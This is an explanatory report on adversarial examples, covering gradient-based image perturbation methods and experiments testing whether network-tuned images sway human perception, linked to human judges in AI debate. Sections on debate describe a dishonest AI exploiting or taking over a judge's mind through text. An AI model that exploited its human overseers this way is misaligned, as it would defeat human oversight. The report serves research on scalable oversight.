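# Adversarial examples that fool human perception and judgment

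## What an adversarial example is, for a machine and for a person

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen to make a system give a wrong answer. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, which are neural networks trained on labelled examples to sort photographs into categories such as "dog" or "truck". Researchers have since asked whether people can also be fooled by pictures or arguments that an optimizer has tuned to mislead them. Misleading arguments matter to AI safety because some plans for supervising very capable AI systems rely on a person to judge what those systems say.

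The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) changed the pixels by about the smallest amount an ordinary image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, switched its label from panda to gibbon with high confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had named the phenomenon a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every image they tried, in every network they studied, they found a very similar image that the network misclassified. Comparing the changes they had searched for with random noise, they found that the damage depended far more on the direction of a change than on its size. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a classifier still got about half right.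 When they instead used a change found by search, roughly a sixteenth as strong, it got none right.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with arithmetic. A simple classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are $n$ values, the weights have average size $m$, and an attacker shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the total. The total then rises by $\epsilon m n$. Since $n$ is about 150,000 for a small colour photograph, this rise can be large even when $\epsilon$ is tiny. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out.

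### How the search works

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, carried the idea over to people, and their formula is a standard one. Let $X$ be the original image, $X_{adv}$ the altered one, and $y_{target}$ the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the image that solves

$$\min_{X_{adv}} \; -\log P(y_{target} \mid X_{adv}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert X_{adv} - X \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

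Here $P$ is the probability that the network assigns to the target label. Its negative logarithm is zero when the network is certain of that label and grows as the probability falls, so making the quantity small means making the network sure of the wrong answer. The condition on the right means that no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$, which researchers usually give on the scale from 0 to 255 that image files use. (Elsayed and colleagues went slightly further and stretched every change until its largest value was exactly $\epsilon$.)

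The change, $X_{adv} - X$, is called the perturbation, and the limit on it is the perturbation size. Instead of limiting the change to each pixel, some researchers limit the total change, measured by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change by this measure that would produce a chosen label. Both limits allow a faint change across the whole image, but only a limit on the total also allows a strong change in one small patch.

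To solve the problem an attacker uses gradient descent, the same method that trains networks, but turned round. In training, the images stay fixed and the network's weights change. In an attack the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The attacker computes, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss $J$ (the quantity being minimized), moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers it, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats:

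$$X^{n} = \mathrm{clip}\left(X^{n-1} - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J),\; [X-\epsilon,\, X+\epsilon]\right).$$

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* with a picture of a bear, altered so that a network labels it as a truck. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only lowers the probability of the correct label and accepts any wrong one. In experiments on people, an altered picture may cause more errors only because it is harder to see, but that explanation is much weaker if the alteration pushes people towards the particular answer the attacker chose.

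### Attacking a system from outside

The method above needs full access to the network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, because the gradient depends on them. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes the usual way to attack a system without that access. The attacker sends inputs to the system, records its answers, trains a substitute on those answers, and attacks the substitute. The substitute is called a surrogate model, meaning a model that an optimizer can search freely in place of the real target. Very often the images that fool the surrogate also fool the original system, which is called transfer.

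Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, but the success rate varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues built examples on each of six digit classifiers and tested them on the other five; the error rate ranged from 2 to 87 percent depending on the pair. An image built to fool several networks at once is more likely to transfer, because a perturbation that works on all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one. Elsayed and colleagues used this approach when they tried to fool people.

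A brain is an extreme case of a system whose internals we can't access. Nobody can read out its parameters or compute how to change each pixel to make a particular person see a cat. An experimenter can instead tune pictures on a surrogate and show people only the results. The surrogate can be one or more neural networks, or a model trained on many recorded human choices.

A success is therefore easier to interpret than a failure. If such a picture sways people, then people and networks share some sensitivity, but if it fails, people may be robust or the surrogate may just have been a poor stand-in for them. Elsayed and colleagues leave both explanations open for people with unlimited viewing time. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) mention an older suggestion, which no failure of transfer can rule out, that each person's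 visual system has its own weak points, and that these stay hidden because it is so hard to target one observer in an experiment.

Machines are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. The main defence is to produce an "adversarially trained" network by training it on adversarial examples so that small perturbations no longer change its answer. In an early trial by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut the error rate under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent on handwritten digits. Photographs are harder to defend. The four strong adversarially trained networks that Reznik and colleagues tested label 71 to 80 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 42 to 62 percent when an attacker can change each pixel's value by up to 4 steps out of 255.

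### What counts as a mistake

OpenAI defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". People often add that the change must be invisible and that the machine's answer must differ from a human's. Elsayed and colleagues reject both conditions. Either one would make an adversarial example for a person impossible by definition. If a change to a picture alters what someone sees, it is perceptible in at least that sense, and if "mistake" meant departing from the human answer, people could never make one. They give the example of deciding whether a number is prime. Hurried people are bad at this, and we want a machine to give the correct answer even when it differs from theirs.

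A more recent definition comes from *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing how natural altered images look. It sets three conditions: human annotators must give the altered image the same majority label as the original, the model's answer must differ from that label, and people must rate the altered image as hardly more modified than an untouched one. These conditions make sense for attacks on machines, but if a group of people takes the model's place, the second condition requires the group's majority answer to differ from itself. Only a lone dissenter could count as fooled, and dissent from a majority is weak evidence of error. The third condition is also hard to meet in practice. Fazlija and colleagues showed 346 participants images from six published attacks, and none of the attacks passed as unmodified.

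Elsayed and colleagues concede that it is awkward to call a person's answer wrong when human opinion is the only authority on a picture, since an altered photograph no longer shows any real scene. They treat the label that people gave the clean photograph as correct, keep the perturbation small enough that it should not change the true category, and check this by looking at the altered picture without a time limit. If a viewer with unlimited time still sees a spider, then a viewer who saw the picture for a fraction of a second and said "snake" made a mistake.

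Unlimited viewing time is a reasonable standard because people take in more of the same picture when they look longer, and they generally trust the second look over the first. But this standard can only reveal errors made by hurried viewers. If a picture fooled someone who had unlimited time, the experimenters would record no error, because they could not tell a fooled observer from an image that had truly become a picture of a snake. Elsayed and colleagues say that work on unhurried viewers will need a better source of truth than people's labels. Some experiments avoid the issue by asking which of two altered pictures looks more like a cat when neither shows one, a question that has no wrong answer but can reveal a bias.

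### From pictures to arguments

Judgment involves more than recognizing what one sees. A juror, a patient or a reviewer decides what to believe after hearing reasons. In this report, an exploit is an input that leads a person to a wrong judgment through something unrelated to whether the claim is true.

The last part of that definition is needed because good arguments also change minds, and people search for those too. A doctor who picks the clearest scan and explains it in the plainest words is choosing an input for its effect on the listener, but the evidence is what changes the listener's mind. A rough test is whether someone arguing the opposite could have used the same means of persuasion equally well. Either side can use flattery, a confident tone or repetition, but only the side that is right can give a valid proof. Honest evidence can also mislead. A fairly run trial may favour the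 worse drug by chance, and a doctor who believes the result is wrong but has not fallen for an exploit.

An argument has no pixels and so no equivalent of $\epsilon$, but adversarial examples for machines don't always need one either. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture, made by any method, as long as it was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle. An adversarial argument likewise requires a settled answer for the person to get wrong. Where no answer key exists, the closest substitute for unlimited viewing time is more effort. In the discussion under *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a reader asks how anyone could measure a judge's error rate on questions without known answers. The reply is that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply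 better answers. This doesn't help with questions that every available human would get wrong.

Exploits would matter most directly in debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.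 The judge knew none of this beforehand and only has to assess the final point in dispute. The proposal depends on a claim, which Irving and colleagues call empirical, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Irving and colleagues ran a small demonstration, with a network as judge, that is a borderline case. Two programs could see a handwritten digit that the judge could not. They took turns revealing single pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could falsify a pixel, but the dishonest program still sometimes won, most often by passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because their rules let the programs reveal only inked pixels, so the honest program could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would need ink. Although every pixel the dishonest program showed was real, its approach still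 counts as an exploit because it chose the pixels for their effect on the judge and against what the whole image showed.

Anyone who plans to rely on a human judge therefore has to ask whether human judgment can be exploited. People make mistakes, especially when hurried, but it is unclear whether some inputs reliably mislead a careful person who has time to think about a question that has a settled answer.

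Even if adversarial examples for people exist, an optimizer may not be able to find them. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial images as lying in small pockets that random sampling around a picture would rarely hit, and they needed gradients to reach them. An optimizer can't get gradients from a person, and every trial takes someone's time. A good enough surrogate for human judgment would remove both obstacles.

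It is unclear whether an opponent in the debate, or the designer who wrote its rules, would notice an adversarial example aimed at the judge. Irving and colleagues consider a system that tries to take over the judge's mind through text. They answer that short statements make this harder and that the opponent can win by pointing out the attempt, but the second defense requires an opponent of roughly equal strength who recognizes the attempt. Designers may miss such errors too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how, when AI systems do safety research, the errors that remain after optimization tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

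## Images tuned against groups of networks and shown to people

Before Elsayed and colleagues' study, nobody had thoroughly tested whether pictures tuned to fool networks also affect human vision, though most researchers assumed they did not. The team tuned pictures on a group of networks and showed them under conditions in which people make mistakes anyway. Thirty-eight people saw photographs for about a fifteenth of a second each and had to say which of two things each one showed.

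### The brief-display experiment

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large public collection with 1,000 specific labels. Few people can identify a Chesapeake Bay retriever, so Elsayed and colleagues merged some of the labels into six familiar categories and paired cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, and broccoli with cabbage. Each session used one pair. They also removed photographs whose overall colour revealed the category, such as those with a large green lawn, which nearly always showed dogs.

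The surrogate was a group of ten image classifiers built to six different designs. For each photograph, the search looked for a perturbation that would make the whole group prefer the other member of the pair, so that a cat became a dog and a dog became a cat. It combined the probabilities $P_k$ from the ten networks into a single one:

$$P_{ens}(y \mid X) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \log P_k(y \mid X)\right).$$

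This is a geometric mean. In practice, it means averaging the networks' raw scores before they are converted into probabilities, which gives each network equal weight in every step of the search. Elsayed and colleagues kept only the altered photographs that fooled all ten networks.

Using a group of networks may also bring out features that people can see. According to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), averaging the perturbations that different networks produce for one image cancels much of their noise and may reveal recognizable shapes, such as a frog. Similarly, in an informal trial, Elsayed and colleagues altered an image of a cat that already looked a little like a dog, and the altered image became markedly less doglike as they reduced the number of networks.

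Elsayed and colleagues also put a blurring layer in front of every network, because a network processes the whole picture at the same sharpness, whereas a person sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze. Someone looking at the middle of the picture would not see a perturbation that relied on fine detail at the edge. Participants sat 61 cm from the screen, so a point $r$ centimetres from the centre of the picture lay at an angle of $\arctan(r/61)$ from the centre of gaze. The layer blurred each point according to that angle, using measurements of the macaque visual system. Gradients can pass through the blur, so the search could take account of what a viewer would see.

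Elsayed and colleagues chose a perturbation size of $\epsilon = 32$ out of 255, an eighth of the full range, to make transfer more likely. This is far larger than the change to the panda, and people could notice it on the screen.

In each trial, a cross appeared for half a second to a second to fix the participant's gaze. The photograph then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten random high-contrast patterns for 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, interrupt the brain's processing of the picture. The participant had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. Elsayed and colleagues let participants practise beforehand with longer displays and feedback, and labelled the buttons to prevent mix-ups.

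With a short display, people make some mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small effect of altering them shows up in the error rate. The short display also leaves little time for later stages of the visual system to send signals back to earlier ones. The networks had no such feedback, so people should resemble them more closely when hurried.

### Why the experiment needed two controls

To separate the effect of tuning from that of visible noise, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down and added it to the same photograph. The flipped version has the same strength and texture, but its strokes no longer line up with the picture, so a dark line that ran along a cat's ear might now cross the carpet. They tested both versions on two networks not used for tuning, one of them adversarially trained. Upright perturbations succeeded 57 to 89 percent of the time, while flipped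 ones changed the answer for no more than about 1.5 percent of images. If people also do worse with the upright version than with the flipped one, the amount of noise can't be the reason.

The flip doesn't rule out the possibility that an upright perturbation hides the parts of a dog that make it recognizable without adding anything catlike. A participant who can't make out the dog will sometimes press "cat". Another condition therefore offered only wrong answers. A participant sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane tuned towards "dog", with a slightly larger perturbation of 40. Half of these pictures were tuned towards each answer. If the perturbations only made pictures less clear, people would pick the targeted answer half the time. A higher rate means that something in the perturbation suggests the target.

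This condition can't show that anyone would abandon a correct answer, because it offers none. The comparison with flipped perturbations tests that.

### Results for hurried viewers

When people had to choose between two wrong answers for an altered photograph, they chose the targeted one significantly more than half the time in all three groups. When the right answer was available, most people were less accurate with upright perturbations than with flipped ones, as these counts from Elsayed and colleagues show.

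| Pair | Participants | Less accurate than on clean photographs | Less accurate than with flipped perturbations | Pull towards the target when both answers were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 | Middle |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 | Strongest |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | Weakest |

The difference between upright and flipped perturbations was clear for pets and vegetables ($p < 0.001$) and borderline for spiders and snakes ($p = 0.05$). Yet when both answer options were wrong, the perturbations influenced choices most in the spiders and snakes group. That group had the fewest participants, which may partly explain this.

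Veerabadran and colleagues later measured the effect and found that, across the three groups, upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with flipped ones. The same perturbations always fooled all ten networks in the group.

Reaction times hint at what people experienced. When both answers were wrong, people answered fastest about spiders and snakes, then pets, then vegetables. The perturbations' effect on their choices was also strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. This effect was statistically significant among quick answers but not among slow ones. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that a successful perturbation made people more confident. When a correct answer was available, people tended to respond more slowly to the adversarial pictures than to the others, perhaps because cues for both answers competed. Only two of those comparisons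 were significant, though. This account is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and the match between speed and strength of effect across groups rests on three averages.

The effect could be strong for a single picture, but there was little data on each one. Six people briefly saw an altered picture of a spider, and 67 percent of the answers were "snake", compared with 25 percent for the clean photograph, which four people saw. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that some perturbations in the altered pictures broke up the outlines of objects, while others strengthened edges, changed textures or exploited dark areas, where a small change in pixel value is easier to see. They did not test which of these changes mattered.

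### What happens without a time limit

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their pictures fooled people with limited time but not people with unlimited time. They had less evidence for the second claim, which they supported by inviting readers to judge the pictures for themselves and by surveying 13 people who could look at the spider for longer.

Veerabadran and colleagues ran a better check, in which fifty people recruited online sorted cats from dogs with no time limit. They got 13.5 percent of the adversarial pictures wrong, compared with 8.9 percent of the control pictures. So the perturbations caused some extra errors even when viewers could take their time, though most answers were right. The researchers accept that some of the difference may come from the perturbation covering parts of the animal, and that this could also explain some of the effect in the brief-display experiment.

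Results may differ for very small images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail photographs, change the labels people give. A few altered pixels can make up much of an animal's head in a thumbnail, so it is hard to say whether the attack misled people or turned the image into one of something else.

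The brief-display experiment appears twice in the literature, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Experiment 1 in the 2023 article by Veerabadran and colleagues reanalyzes data from the same people Elsayed and colleagues tested in their 2018 paper. The participant numbers match (38 people, of whom 35 sorted pets, 24 spiders and snakes, and 32 vegetables), and the 2023 article's data statement confirms that Elsayed and colleagues first presented the experiment. The brief-display result therefore still needs an independent replication. The new evidence in the 2023 article comes from its later experiments.

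### Choosing between two altered pictures

In those experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations. They showed two versions of one photograph side by side until the participant chose between them, asking a question such as which looked more like a cat. Since both versions showed the same thing, the main content of the photograph could not determine the answer, and a faint influence from the perturbations could show up in the choices.

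The perturbation size ranged from 2 to 16. Six networks together served as the surrogate, and the search favoured perturbations that still worked when the picture was rotated, shrunk or shifted, because online participants view different screens from different angles and distances. About 100 people took part for each target. The task had 104 choices, eight of which had an obvious answer, and it ended early for people who got these wrong.

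In Experiment 2, 389 participants saw two versions of a picture, for example of a cat. One version had been tuned to look more like a cat to the networks and the other less, and participants picked the more catlike one. They agreed with the networks 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. But sharpening a picture might make it a better picture of anything, and blurring might do the opposite, so a preference for sharp pictures could produce this result without any sensitivity to cats as such.

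In Experiment 3 the photograph showed something other than the target. One version carried a perturbation towards "cat", and the other carried the same perturbation flipped left to right. This is a stricter control than turning it upside down, because the left and right halves of a scene usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. The 396 participants favoured the tuned version by 5 to 7 points over chance. Both versions had the same amount of noise, but a follow-up test found that the tuned version looked more distorted. Veerabadran and colleagues report that perceived distortion did not account for the choices.

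Experiment 4, with 389 participants, addresses both problems. One version of a photograph was tuned towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the more catlike picture, and in others the more trucklike one. Someone who always preferred the sharper or more distorted picture would choose the same one both times, agreeing with the networks on one question and disagreeing on the other. Instead, people's choices changed with the question, and they again agreed with the networks 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The weakness of this design is that it asks odd questions, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat. Participants may interpret such questions differently, but confusion alone would push their answers towards an even split.

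Participants also knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, so some may have tried to guess the machine's answer. Even so, they could only have guessed correctly by picking up something from the perturbation.

The bias appeared for every target in all three experiments and grew with the perturbation size. Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced it, or that people responded only to conspicuous changes such as a texture painted across a clear sky. The networks were much worse at predicting which pictures would sway people. Across images, the correlation between the human bias and that of a network outside the group ranged from 0.13 to 0.29, so the network's response did not account for most of the variation in how strongly pictures swayed people.

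### How large the effect is

At the smallest perturbation size, 2 out of 255, participants in Experiment 4 chose the answer the perturbation favored on 52 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Given the same kind of choice, a network that was not used in the search for perturbations did so 85.3 percent of the time. If the perturbation determined the answer on some trials and the rest were random guesses, it determined 4 percent of the participants' answers and about 71 percent of the network's.

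Nobody could detect such a small effect in a single person. Over 100 fair coin tosses, the share of heads typically differs from half by about 5 percentage points, which is enough to hide a bias of 2 points. Detecting the bias reliably takes hundreds of participants, and with that many, Veerabadran and colleagues detected it at every perturbation size.

Some of the gap between people and networks comes from inattention, since a bored participant picks at random. Veerabadran and colleagues think differences between human and machine vision matter more. People learn from much richer experience than a set of labelled photographs, and they use their eyes for many tasks besides naming objects. Human vision also represents depth and relies heavily on feedback. Researchers have found that making networks more like human vision in any of these ways makes them more robust, but the 2023 experiments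 did not test whether any of these differences explains the human results.

*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports that perturbations have much stronger effects on people when the surrogate networks used to generate them are adversarially trained.

### Why a biased choice is not a changed perception

People can reliably favor one picture in a forced choice without seeing a different object in it. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Neither picture looked anything like a cat to them, and they still saw the original object clearly.

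A textbook model of such decisions shows how both things can be true. The viewer forms a slightly random impression of how catlike each picture is and picks the higher one. If the tuned picture seems more catlike by $\Delta$ on average, and the random variation in the comparison has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then

$$P(\text{choose the tuned picture}) = \Phi(\Delta / \sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 52 percent gives $\Delta / \sigma \approx 0.05$. The tuned picture seems more catlike by only a twentieth of the random variation between one comparison and the next. That is enough to tip a few choices when the task removes every other reason to choose. To make someone call a vase a cat, the impression of a cat would have to overtake the impression of a vase, which is a far larger change.

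Veerabadran and colleagues showed people adversarial pictures one at a time and asked what each one showed. People made relatively few errors, even at a perturbation size of 16.

The paired experiments therefore provide strong evidence that people and networks share a sensitivity to the perturbations, but their questions had no wrong answers, so they provide almost no evidence that the perturbations cause people to make mistakes. Such mistakes appear only in the brief-display data and perhaps in the small excess of errors among the 50 unhurried viewers.

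### Which networks make the best surrogates

Elsayed and colleagues suspected that imitating the retina was important for transfer. Veerabadran and colleagues kept the blurring layer for Experiments 2 to 4 but found no reliably strong benefit from it. They then asked whether the design of the networks mattered.

Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks with self-attention networks. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and builds up from local patterns to larger ones, a design inspired by visual neuroscience. A self-attention network cuts the image into patches and lets every patch draw information from every other, a method first developed for language. The team trained both kinds on the same images, and they reached almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 86.3 and 86.6 percent.

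In a repeat of Experiment 4, convolutional and self-attention perturbations both swayed people. Participants followed the convolutional ones on 51.5 percent of trials and the self-attention ones on 52.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.062$). Both figures are lower than in the original experiment, whose surrogate combined six networks rather than two. This fits the idea that larger groups transfer better, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

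In Experiment 5, 396 participants compared two versions of the same photograph, both perturbed towards the same target at size 16, one using each kind of network. They judged the self-attention version to be more like the target by a margin of 10 to 13 percentage points. Differences in brightness or contrast did not explain this result.

Shape may be part of the reason. Earlier research had found that self-attention networks rely more on shape and less on texture than convolutional networks do, as people also tend to. The two networks here fit that pattern, but the gap was modest. On a test that sets shape against texture, the self-attention network went by shape 46.9 percent of the time and the convolutional one 41.7 percent. The self-attention network's perturbations also contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the photograph. People were more likely to prefer the perturbation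 with more edges, but the correlation was only 0.16. Edges therefore explain a small part of the preference at most, and nobody varied edges alone to test whether they affect people's choices.

Veerabadran and colleagues argue from these results that people and networks share a sensitivity to the higher-order statistics of natural images. Unlike simple statistics such as average brightness and contrast, these describe how groups of pixels vary together, for example how short edges join into a contour or how fur differs from grass. Networks pick up these regularities from training on millions of photographs, as people do from a lifetime of looking at the world. An image change that exploits them to alter a network's response will therefore also shift a person's judgment slightly in the same direction.

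The main evidence for this account is that images tuned against networks with very different designs influence people's judgments. If transfer depended on a network being built like the visual cortex, images tuned against self-attention networks should have influenced people less, but they influenced people at least as much. This counts against one rival explanation but doesn't establish which statistics people respond to. Veerabadran and colleagues mostly infer the shared statistics from the transfer itself, and the weak correlations across individual images are compatible with considerable differences between human and machine vision.

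### Photographs of politicians

Both groups of researchers warned about misuse. Elsayed and colleagues imagined someone altering a politician's photograph so that voters found the face unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues discussed the same example more cautiously. They wrote that their results suggest an attack could make a politician look slightly more like a cat, but that they don't know whether one could target an impression such as trustworthiness. They added that a weak effect on each person could still be reliable across a population.

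That warning is a conjecture. For it to hold, a perturbation would also have to shift a social impression, and the shift would have to persist despite everything else a voter knows. The experiments showed a lean of a few points only when participants had no other reason to choose, unlike voters in an election.

The most similar later experiments use changes that anyone can see. In *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023), Roygaga, Krinsky and colleagues used a generative model to edit faces to look more or less trustworthy, dominant or attractive, and showed the results to 54 people. When they edited real faces for trustworthiness, the majority of viewers saw the intended change in 52 percent of pairs and the opposite change in 24 percent. On synthetic faces, the figures were 48 and 11 percent. Trustworthiness was harder to control than the other two traits. Some of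 the edits also made the faces look younger, so viewers might have been reacting to apparent age.

Emotional expressions are another possible target. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) describes 1,678 generated faces whose emotions a network could not confidently classify. The experiment collected 22,450 judgments of the faces from 66 people, and their answers varied a good deal. But creating faces that people disagree about is easier than pushing everyone towards a chosen answer, and an expression, unlike honesty, is visible in the face.

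Changing how trustworthy someone looks may not change what people do either. Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025) used deepfakes to animate advisers' faces so that they looked more or less trustworthy, in *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*. As the title reports, people's perceptual judgments were resistant to the manipulation. Voting is a very different decision, so this is only weak evidence against the conjecture.

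Visible edits can change people's choices. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) repeatedly edited pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates so that vision-language models, which are AI systems that answer questions about images, would choose them. They then tested the pictures on 154 people. When the edits came from the team's own search method, people chose the final picture in 66 percent of comparisons and the original in 29 percent. A single edit, made by asking for a more appealing picture, reached 59 percent, and the further gain from the search narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.057$). A second method produced a clear gain, from 56 to 68 percent.

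Transfer to people was weaker when Cherep and colleagues directly compared the final pictures from three search methods. One of the models chose pictures from the best method 77 percent of the time and pictures from the worst 13 percent. People hardly distinguished between the methods, with scores of 52, 51 and 48 percent. Much of what influenced the models' choices beyond ordinary attractiveness seems to have had little effect on people.

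Cherep and colleagues stress that their edits are not adversarial perturbations. An edit might add a suit and an office background to a job candidate's portrait, which an employer can see and may have reasons to care about. A direct test of the conjecture would apply the design of Experiment 4 to faces. Participants would see two versions of one portrait with pixel values changed by a few levels, one tuned towards "trustworthy" and the other towards an unrelated trait. Each participant would answer a question about each trait for the same pair.

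## Stronger image effects, and where networks and people part

In the paired tests, perturbations made with ordinary networks shifted people's answers by a few percentage points. Perturbations tuned on adversarially trained networks changed most of the answers. These networks still classify many pictures differently from people, so they can be good surrogates even though their perception doesn't match ours.

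### How adversarial training changes a network

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the training loop. The training program first looks for perturbations, within a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, that most increase the network's loss on the current photographs. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed photographs, and repeats. With $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for a photograph, $y$ for its label and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the goal is

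$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

The inner part is the attack and the outer part is ordinary training.

An ordinary network can use any pattern that separates the categories in its training photographs, including faint textures that people ignore. The easiest way to change its answer is to fake those textures, which doesn't affect people. Adversarial training makes the textures useless to the network, because an attacker can erase or fake them within the limit on how much the image can change. The network has to rely on patterns that take a larger change to fake, such as outlines and body parts, which people also rely on. This makes the network harder to fool, but the images that do fool it are more likely to fool people too.

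McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, found support for this in models of the brain. They fitted many networks to brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs, so that each network predicted activity in regions that respond to faces, bodies or places. The networks predicted about equally well, but a perturbation that shifted one ordinary network's predictions often failed to shift another's. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks carried over more widely and looked meaningful. The study tested transfer only between models, and the brain itself might respond differently.

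### The nine-way experiment

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested such perturbations on 119 people recruited online. (This work also appeared as *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, so the two titles count as one piece of evidence.) Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, about three times as long as in the brief-display experiment, with no mask afterwards. Participants then pressed one of nine buttons, labelled dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect, with no time limit. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. The researchers used errors on these trials to measure how often each person pressed a button carelessly, and corrected for it.

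The surrogates were four versions of the network ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, the search produced one untargeted version, which only had to lose its original label, and eight targeted versions, one for each of the other categories. Gaziv and colleagues focused on perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 30 because they estimated that random noise up to that size does not change people's answers.

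At a perturbation size of 30, untargeted perturbations from the network trained with a limit of 3 moved about 90 percent of answers away from the original category. Targeted perturbations led people to choose the target category about 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would pick the target 11 percent of the time, and someone who still saw the original animal would rarely choose it. The ordinary network's perturbations barely disrupted people's answers and did not steer them towards a target.

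The effect on people depended on the limit used in adversarial training. The network trained with a limit of 1 was a worse guide to what would change people's answers than the one trained with a limit of 3. Raising the limit to 10 still gave strong effects, but it took a somewhat larger perturbation to change people's answers as often.

In follow-up tests, untargeted perturbations disrupted people's answers about as often at all viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so hurry doesn't explain these results. The targeted effect didn't depend on the particular photographs either. It was 51 percent for pictures of the same animals from another source and 55 percent for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. But the researchers needed about twice the perturbation to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second network with the same training.

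### Comparing the sizes

The effect might be larger simply because the perturbations were. Checking this takes some arithmetic, since the paired experiments limited the change to each pixel value and the nine-way experiment limited the total. Gaziv and colleagues used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values, and each value ran from 0 to 1. An L2 change of 30, spread evenly, moves every value by

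$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.077 \times 255 \approx 20 \text{ steps out of } 255.$$

Conversely, if each value in a picture of this size can change by at most $\epsilon$ steps, the L2 change is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 1.5\,\epsilon$.

| Change | L2 norm | Typical shift per value, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Paired choices, smallest perturbation | at most 3 | at most 2 |
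| Paired choices, largest perturbation | at most 24 | at most 16 |
| Brief display, right answer available | at most 49 | at most 32 |
| Nine-way experiment | 30 | 20 |
| Two unrelated ImageNet photographs | about 130 | about 85 |

The perturbations that moved 60 percent of answers to a target were about ten times as large as those that gave a 52 percent result when people chose between two pictures. This difference in size and the different questions people were asked account for much of the contrast between the two results.

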